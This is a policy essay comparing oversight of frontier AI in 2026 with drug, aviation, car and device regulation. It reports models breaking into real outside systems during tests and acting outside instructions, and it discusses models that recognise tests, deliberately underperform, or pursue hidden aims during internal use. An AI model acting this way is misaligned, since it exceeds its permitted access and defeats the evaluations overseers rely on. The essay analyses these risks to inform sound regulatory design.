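METR had much better access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

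The better access also affected the verdict on the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the evidence. Aircraft makers also keep much of their certification data confidential, but the FAA can refuse a certificate, while METR can only publish its opinion, on terms the developer has agreed to.

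### Government tests that nobody has to take

The federal government began its own testing scheme under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

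An American drug maker also waits 30 days before its first trial of a new drug on people, but the FDA can put the trial on hold during that time. Section 3 of the order gives the government no such power, and states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The scheme also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

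On 4 August, officials went through the framework for these reviews with the large developers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had decided not to publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train a model to pass tests they haven't seen. But it also means a small AI company can't find out what the government will look for, whereas an aircraft maker can read all 71 objectives for its most critical software before writing any of it.

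The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models before the agencies decide. It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not specify who should get it.

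### When the government took models offline

In mid-2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic take its Claude Fable and Mythos models offline, which showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. These controls let the government require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners, and a developer with customers worldwide can't easily exclude them. The Congressional Research Service attributes the suspension to a model's advanced cyber capabilities and contrasts it with the voluntary order. The models later returned, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a general-release model.

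This did not contradict the executive order. Section 3 rules out a licence only under its own authority, and section 5 does not change the agencies' existing legal powers. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary tests therefore has to consider what the government might do if the developer declines.

The suspension was the closest thing in American AI policy to grounding an airliner. But when the FAA grounded the MD-11, it named an unsafe condition in the design and told operators to inspect and correct it before flying again. Export law governs who may receive a technology and sets no safety standard that a developer could meet to have the suspension lifted, so the outcome depends heavily on negotiation with officials.

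### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, accept outside audits, and have an independent committee of each board review reports on how well the controls work (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

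Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI "morally binding," but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026) was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and saw the beginnings of a standard for self-regulation, though some questions remained open.

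The accord could still matter in court because, like other voluntary standards, it can be evidence of reasonable care. A company that promised audits and skipped them would have to explain why. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

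### State laws and the European code

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and Trump opposes one. The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

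*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets the companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise. The law also makes them disclose the evidence and allows the government to check it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

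Under SB 53, an AI company that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law, but the act does not let California refuse a release. Carmakers take on a similar legal obligation when they certify a car, except that a government agency wrote the standards they must meet. An AI company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by making the framework vaguer.

The European Union goes further. In addition to the rules for products, its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 spells them out. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply to all these makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory with one of the most capable models must assess the model's risks, generally with help from independent evaluators, and report on it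 to the EU's AI Office by the time it goes on the market.

The company does not have to wait for the office to approve that report. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. NHTSA regulates cars in roughly the same way.

### Retraining, new tools and new instructions

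A developer can change how a model behaves by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting it to new tools. Letting a model run programs on the internet may affect safety more than retraining it would, even though the model itself stays the same. No rule in America or Europe requires developers to get permission for any of these changes.

SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but does not define how much modification is substantial. Under the European code, a developer must revise its report if a change seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This test resembles the one for changes to 510(k) devices and has the same weakness, which is that the maker is the first to decide whether a change meets it.

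### Incidents, and who investigates them

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

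The fourth incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but it investigated its own product. No public body has the job of examining such incidents and criticising everyone involved, as the NTSB does for transport accidents.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had acted outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that its general-release models have, so the result is a poor guide to how often a customer's copy would do the same. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, alongside an independent report.

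Neither company policy nor state law guarantees that the public will hear about the next incident. SB 53, as California passed it, defines a critical safety incident mainly as one that involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or one in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If a model breaks into a company's computers but hurts nobody, the incident may fall outside that definition. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has a similar gap.

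### Who pays

AI developers have no federal approval to protect them from lawsuits, of the kind that protected Medtronic over its catheter. Their liability is still unclear. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that it was uncertain which laws apply to harm done by chatbots.

A class action against OpenAI may answer part of the question. It was filed after the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. According to Duball, *The New York Times* has reported that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the hack. If the case reaches trial, it may bring out more such evidence, as the suits against Tesla and General Motors did. A developer's ability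 to pay is a harder problem, because a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt even a very rich company.

European law will soon be clearer, at least in the countries that have adopted the new product liability rules.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for slower development, arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the most advanced work generally. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei rejects a general pause as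 infeasible and undesirable.

The power to block training would allow a model to be stopped well before release. Of the four industries, only drug makers face anything similar, because they need permission to start a clinical trial.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model on its own, by at least six weeks to January 2027, and stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. It is continuing smaller-scale research.

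Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that the man calling for a slower race was winning it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can pay for auditors and withstand long waits more easily than a small one. It fits the voluntary steps less well, because those slow Anthropic down without restricting its competitors.

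In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks even the best of Anthropic's practices are still badly inadequate, though Amodei hopes they will lead rivals to improve their own. Anthropic's lobbying has also given critics some grounds for complaint. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. In his new essay, Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

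Amodei also wants developers to remain open to lawsuits even when they comply with the new law, whereas full FDA approval shields device makers. But under his essay's proposal, developers would be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is a negligence standard rather than the strict liability that usually applies to a manufacturing defect such as a cracked vial.

### Where the four industries have a counterpart

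Most of the present arrangement resembles the American treatment of cars.

| Part of the system | Position in December 2026 | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The developer | Self-certification of American cars, but without federal standards |
| Evidence | A risk report that the developer writes; outside tests if it agrees, or under the European code | The safety case in the draft SELF DRIVE Act |
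| Later changes | The developer decides, and sometimes has to update a report | Wireless updates to American cars |
| After release | Incident reports to some states and the EU; the European Commission can order withdrawal | NHTSA's crash reports and recalls |
| Liability | Ordinary law, with no protection from approval | Cars and 510(k) devices |

Only the export controls resembled licensing, though the power over training that Amodei proposed would too. The 30-day review follows a timetable like that of a licensing process, but it includes no power to refuse approval.

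Some features of AI releases have no real counterpart in the other industries. A model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test because engineers had programmed them to. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, so the product helped to check the case for its own safety. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

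The largest difference is that an AI model can do much of its work before release. AI developers routinely use unreleased models in their own research, while Boeing can't use an uncertified airliner to design the next one. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A requirement for approval only at the point of sale would not have affected it.

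## Which features would work for frontier AI

The FDA can require a drug maker to run tests and can keep the drug off the market if the results are unsatisfactory. Carpenter and Ezell call this combination approval regulation and ask whether it would work for frontier AI. Approval regulation needs an identifiable product and firm, risks that tests can measure, testing and development that the regulator can observe, and enforceable rules. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

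### What a regulator would need

Regulators can easily identify the firms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but the product is harder to define. A drug is a single molecule, so the FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model may behave differently after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or when another company connects it to new tools. The regulator may then learn little about one version from a report of harm from another. The company that adds the tools may also know too little about the model to test it properly.

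Measuring the risks is the weakest point. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to look for it and how often to expect it. Nobody can put a probability on most AI catastrophes, and some may be of a kind nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers have since become better at measuring a model's capabilities, such as how well it hacks, but they are much worse at predicting how it will behave.

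Drug trials take place in clinics and hospitals, where many outsiders see them, whereas AI developers run most of their tests in private. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no comparable workforce. Training is easier to detect, because a large run needs a data centre whose owner can see how much computing power the customer uses.

An American agency could enforce its rules against American companies, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing a model for anyone to download. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, but they don't think either is permanent. The federal drug law of 1906 only let the government act against drugs already on sale, and the power to refuse approval came decades later. European drug regulators were less strict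 than the FDA for a long time, but they moved towards its standards instead of weakening them. If AI regulation develops as gradually, a catastrophe may happen before it is strong enough.

AI therefore isn't ready for the FDA's whole system, but some features of the four industries' approval systems depend on fewer of these conditions than others.

### Evidence in proportion to the danger

Aviation regulators require the most evidence for systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Each system has a known job, so engineers can work out what would happen if it failed. But a general-purpose model may help one person with homework and another with designing a virus, so a regulator would have to classify it by the worst thing it can do.

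In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed similar rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. But a developer's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on AI research would be exempt even if its model could design a virus. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computing in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

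Developers already do some of this voluntarily. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies include plans to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the matching safeguards are ready.

Requiring more evidence of safety for systems that could cause more severe harm should work for AI, provided that someone other than the developer checks the severity rating and assumes that the safeguards will fail. Boeing rated the severity of an MCAS malfunction too low because it counted on pilots to correct it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting on a filter to stop misuse.

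### Models that recognise a test

Tests on a model are useful only if the model behaves the same way for testers as for customers. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach advanced models to behave well only when someone is testing them.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks it does for customers. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 test runs without a failure should give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than that. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the runs can reveal the problem, and the model has a 74 per cent chance of passing. The testers would need 30,000 runs to reach 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough.

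A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. More tests of the same kind don't solve either problem. Testers can make the tests more like real work, study the model's internal activity, or watch what it does for a small group of real customers. Each method has gaps, so the developer also needs safeguards that would still work if the model were trying to get round them. This is close to aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. For example, a separate check on internet access means that protection doesn't depend only on the model behaving well.

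### Checking how the developer trained the model

When product tests aren't enough to establish safety, drug makers and aviation regulators also look at how the product was made. AI developers have a similar reason to keep evidence about training. A finished model may recognise a test, but it can't change the records of its training data if the developer stores them where no model has write access.

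A regulator could require developers to record the data they used, the behaviour they rewarded and the results of tests they ran during training. If a fault appeared later, engineers could look for the step that caused it and check other models trained in the same way. Developers could also try a new training method on small models first, as drug engineers begin with small batches.

Careful work is evidence of safety only if it usually produces safe results. In aviation, decades of airline service support that assumption. A frontier AI developer would need 59 acceptable models in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its training process yields an acceptable model at least 95 per cent of the time. Frontier developers train far fewer models than that, and they keep changing the method. Training records would help find faults, but they couldn't replace tests of the finished model.

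AI systems that help with development need checking too. Under EASA's standard for tools, a model that grades its successor's tests would need qualification unless someone independently checked every grade.

### Permission before internal use

Testing a new drug or airliner can hurt people, so regulators restrict the tests themselves. Drug makers need the FDA's agreement before they first test a drug on people. A new airliner makes its test flights under an experimental certificate, which limits what it may do before the FAA approves the design.

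Testing AI can also cause harm. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In a factory, installation qualification should catch a wrong connection like that, and AI developers could check their test environments the same way without any new science.

Using a model inside the company is a larger risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, warns that a model with hidden aims could help build its own successors, and that a company whose models speed up its research could gain enormous power before the public noticed. It recommends testing for hidden aims before internal use, limiting who may use the model and for what, and reporting to selected officials in advance.

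Stix and colleagues reviewed several older industries and gave most attention to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. They also read more than 20 American and European laws and bills on AI. In most of them, "deploy" could cover internal use as well as public release, so some existing laws may already apply to internal use.

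However, they address their recommendations to the companies, which would still make the final decision. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capabilities research has the same limitation, because nobody outside the company can refuse permission when the wait ends.

A stronger version would follow the drug rules. A developer would send an agency its results from smaller models and from tests during training, then wait 30 days before using the new model in its own research. The agency could order a hold during that time. One objection is that nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous without running it. Drug makers have the same problem, so they test on animals first and then on a few volunteers. An AI developer could first have a small team run the model on a sealed computer system, then apply for permission before giving the model access to its research systems.

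This rule would fill the largest gap in the current arrangements, but it would be hard to enforce. An agency can see a product launch, but it would need inspectors or informants inside the company to find out about secret internal use. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could provide some of that information if they were free to report to the agency.

### Who should do the reviewing

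AI developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, so an agency would be tempted to delegate reviews to the developers, as the FAA does with aircraft makers. The FAA can at least make the most important findings itself, though it didn't do so with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A new AI agency might have too few experts to review anything itself.

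Anthropic's June proposal would rely on outside evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. They would see the full risk report and the most capable models, and would publish their own assessment. To prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay for the evaluations. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

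Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would remove the conflict of interest that affects Europe's notified bodies, but it would do little good with only two or three evaluators to choose from. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of evaluators doesn't exist yet, but would still require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's passing.

Delegated reviewers on the developer's payroll could reasonably handle routine findings, such as whether a report is complete. They should not have the final say on dangerous capabilities, because their employer would lose money if approval were refused.

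### Reporting mistakes

AI developers could use something like the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA, since their staff see problems that never reach the public.

Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would report critical safety incidents to an agency within 15 days, and the public couldn't obtain the reports through records requests. The proposal would also forbid companies to punish staff for raising concerns in good faith or to use contracts to keep them from doing so. But its definition of a critical incident resembles California's, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. Unlike NASA, the agency that received the reports could also seek penalties.

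A separate body without enforcement powers could collect reports of the smaller incidents, remove the names and warn other developers, so that warnings would not stay inside one company, as United's did in 1974. AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a fault one company finds in its model may also exist in its competitors' models.

Protected reporting would be among the easiest features to adopt. It requires no agreement on how safe a model has to be, and Congress could set it up without deciding whether AI needs licences. AI also has an advantage over aviation, because developers can search the records of what a hosted model did, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents, while NASA has to wait for a pilot to submit a report.

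### Recall

Recall suits AI hosted on the developer's own computers better than it suits cars, provided the developer can recognise dangerous conversations among all the others. The developer can withdraw a model or restore an older version within hours, and can release a new version to a small share of customers first. Rare failures that testing misses can also appear soon after release. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations, testers who run 100,000 have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but if customers have 100 million a day, it will happen about ten times on the first day.

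Withdrawing a model can't undo everything it has done. For example, someone who has already used it to get instructions for making a weapon will still have them. A sudden withdrawal may also harm businesses that have built the model into their own services, so they need an older version to fall back on.

A developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain, and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards. A regulator should therefore require more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as a hosted service. The evidence should include tests with the safeguards removed. The regulator could also require the developer to host the model for several months first and allow it to publish the weights only if no serious problem appears.

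That would delay the benefits of open models, which researchers can study and small companies can adapt cheaply. It also wouldn't apply to weights published abroad.

### Failure rates as a target

Some researchers want AI to have a numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority choose an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, and that testers check whether the system meets it. They point out that choosing the rate is a decision about values, so engineers should not make it alone. The proposal would force governments to state how much risk they accept, which the UN rules for driverless cars leave unstated.

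Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a vision system for automatic braking, though they have not certified a real one. Testers take pictures in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, add glare, scratches or noise, and record how close it comes to a mistake. They then use a bell curve to estimate how often it would fail. Finally they average the results over many pictures and add a margin of error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of pictures needed:

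n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong and t is the margin of error. For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 billion billion pictures. The zero-failure formula would need 4.6 billion clean results, which is still far too many for most tests. Starting with pictures the system already recognises also leaves out pedestrians it never recognises.

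A bigger problem with using the method for chatbots is that it covers random variation but not deliberate attacks, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. People who want to misuse a model will look for the inputs that make it fail. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000, an attacker who automates 30,000 varied attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through. Levy and Perl also cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

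Numerical targets are still useful for narrow failures that testers can count, such as a filter missing known types of dangerous requests. They would give a false sense of precision about catastrophes.

### Likeness to an older model

The 510(k) route for medical devices assumes that an older device has proved reasonably safe and that the new one is much like it. Neither assumption suits a new generation of AI models. The old model may have been in use for only a year, and developers build a new one to do things the old one couldn't.

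Approval by likeness makes more sense for near-copies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model with much the same design and training data as an existing one might not count as new. Regulators could approve a smaller, cheaper version of a reviewed model this way if tests showed that it was no more dangerous and its safeguards were just as strong.

Each new model should be compared with the last version that had a full review. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would publish a new system card, a safety document, for a model that is "materially more capable" than any it has previously deployed. If 10 per cent counted as material, five successive releases, each 9 per cent more capable than the last, would not require a new card, even though the fifth would be 54 per cent more capable than the original. Small changes accumulated in the same way in the metal-on-metal hip implant.

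### A change-control table for one model

Developers change their models so often that a full review of every change would be impractical. Predetermined change control plans, like those for medical devices, are a promising alternative for changes the developer can describe in advance, because the developer and the regulator agree on the tests before anyone knows the results.

Suppose an agency with the power to refuse has fully reviewed a hosted model, and the developer now wants to make five changes. The rules could look like this:

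| Change | Evidence | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| A new safety filter | It blocks everything in a fresh test set that the old filter blocked, and does not refuse too many harmless requests | None for a stricter filter, only a notice on the day; prior approval for a looser one |
| Fine-tuning | All the original tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards, with some new questions, and a comparison with the last fully reviewed version | None if an agreed plan covers it and the model passes; otherwise 30 days' notice, during which the agency can object |
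| New tools | Tests of the model and tools together in a sealed system, attempts to misuse them, and proof that staff can disconnect them | Notice for tools that only look things up or calculate; prior approval for tools that can act on outside systems |
| More computing per answer | Capability tests at the highest setting that customers can buy, with many attempts at each task | None up to the limit already tested; prior approval above it |
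| A new base model | A full set of tests, training records and an assessment by an assigned outside evaluator | Permission before internal use, then separate approval before release |

The filter rule follows the American drug rules in making a safeguard easier to add than to remove. A developer that discovers a dangerous gap should be able to close it the same day. A change that tightens a filter in one respect but loosens it in another should count as loosening it.

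After fine-tuning a model, the developer needs to rerun all the original tests, because fine-tuning may affect any of the model's abilities. The developer also needs to add some new questions, because the model may have learned the answers to the old ones. With a plan in place, the developer could still release a new version every week.

The rule for new tools is strictest when the tools let a model act on outside systems. If a model can only write text, a person has to carry out its suggestions, but a model that can run programs and send messages can carry them out itself, including the mistaken ones.

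An increase in computing per answer is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 1 per cent of its attempts. A customer who can pay for 300 attempts, and can tell which ones worked, has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A test that allowed a single attempt would make the model look harmless. The agency therefore has to approve both the model and a limit on computing.

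The developer would sort its changes first, as in the other industries, so it might call a major change minor. Notices would let the agency move a change to a higher category, as the FDA can with moderate changes to drugs. The developer also needs to test simultaneous changes together, since a new tool combined with more computing could cause a surprise like the one with Waymo's cars and school buses.

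Customers who write their own instructions or add their own tools are harder to cover because they often lack the knowledge and access to test a frontier model. The simplest solution is for the developer's approval to include limits that customers can't remove. A customer who wanted to go beyond those limits would have to ask the developer, which would then apply to the agency.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

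Several people proposed drug-style approval for AI in 2023, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recommended it to Congress, and Stein and Dunlop, who argued in a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute that developers should have to prove their models were safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of modern AI, backed the idea in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton said on a podcast that drug companies spend about a billion dollars to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement. He guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two, partly because people are already using AI to improve AI (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

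Hinton is right that the developer should have to produce the evidence, since it knows the model best and profits from it. But the comparison with drugs doesn't settle what the evidence should be. A drug trial can show whether a medicine helps people with a particular illness, but no equivalent trial exists for a model with countless uses. Cost is also a problem, since a billion dollars is twice the yearly AI revenue of the smallest companies that Anthropic's proposal might cover.

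In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers to base AI regulation on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test each frontier model, and the government could block or reverse its release, but only over the four risks in Anthropic's proposal. That limit makes the system more workable, because the government wouldn't have to judge whether a chatbot is good for its users. Amodei adds that AI may later need stricter rules if it comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

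In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. The administration later appeared to soften its position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June ruled out compulsory approval.

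Critics of approval worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that many models are in use for only 10 to 15 months, and that a frontier model can help doctors read scans or engineers find weaknesses in software. Holding one back could do more harm than delaying a new treatment. This is a decisive argument against a review anywhere near as long as the seven or eight years that Amodei gives for a typical drug. A 30-day review, however, would take up only 7 to 10 per cent of a model's useful life, and customers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The delay would be more harmful if attackers already had an equally strong model and defenders were still waiting for theirs, so an agency would need a quick way to give defenders early access.

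Another objection is that approval would protect the largest companies. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that mandatory vetting would harm innovation and competition while doing little for security. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, which is much more sympathetic to regulation, also warns of "check-box certification" and of companies capturing the regulator. When Anthropic published its plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Exempting small developers would reduce the danger of protecting large companies, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

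The Cato Institute (2026) argues that officials with the power to approve models would probably punish companies they disliked, and that the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to express themselves. Anthropic's proposal includes several possible protections against such political abuse. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require the agency to go to court. The first has a serious drawback, because the agency could do nothing if its own experts spotted a danger that the evaluators had missed.

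Politics can influence government decisions about AI even without a licensing law. The government took Anthropic's models offline in 2026 under export controls that set no safety standard. Cato itself thinks that the supposedly voluntary tests share most of the faults of compulsory vetting and may make some of them worse. Published criteria and a fast appeal to a judge would protect companies better than an informal system in which officials can apply pressure without giving reasons.

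Outside audits, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues support, could start sooner. Auditors can look for gaps in a company's evidence before anyone has agreed on a pass mark, and their reports would help develop the measurements that approval needs. But auditors can only report what they find, so Anthropic was free to carry on after METR criticised its August safety case. Audits may be enough for a hosted model that its developer can correct within hours, if the government can also suspend the model quickly. They come too late for weights people have already downloaded, or for a model that has already helped build its successor.
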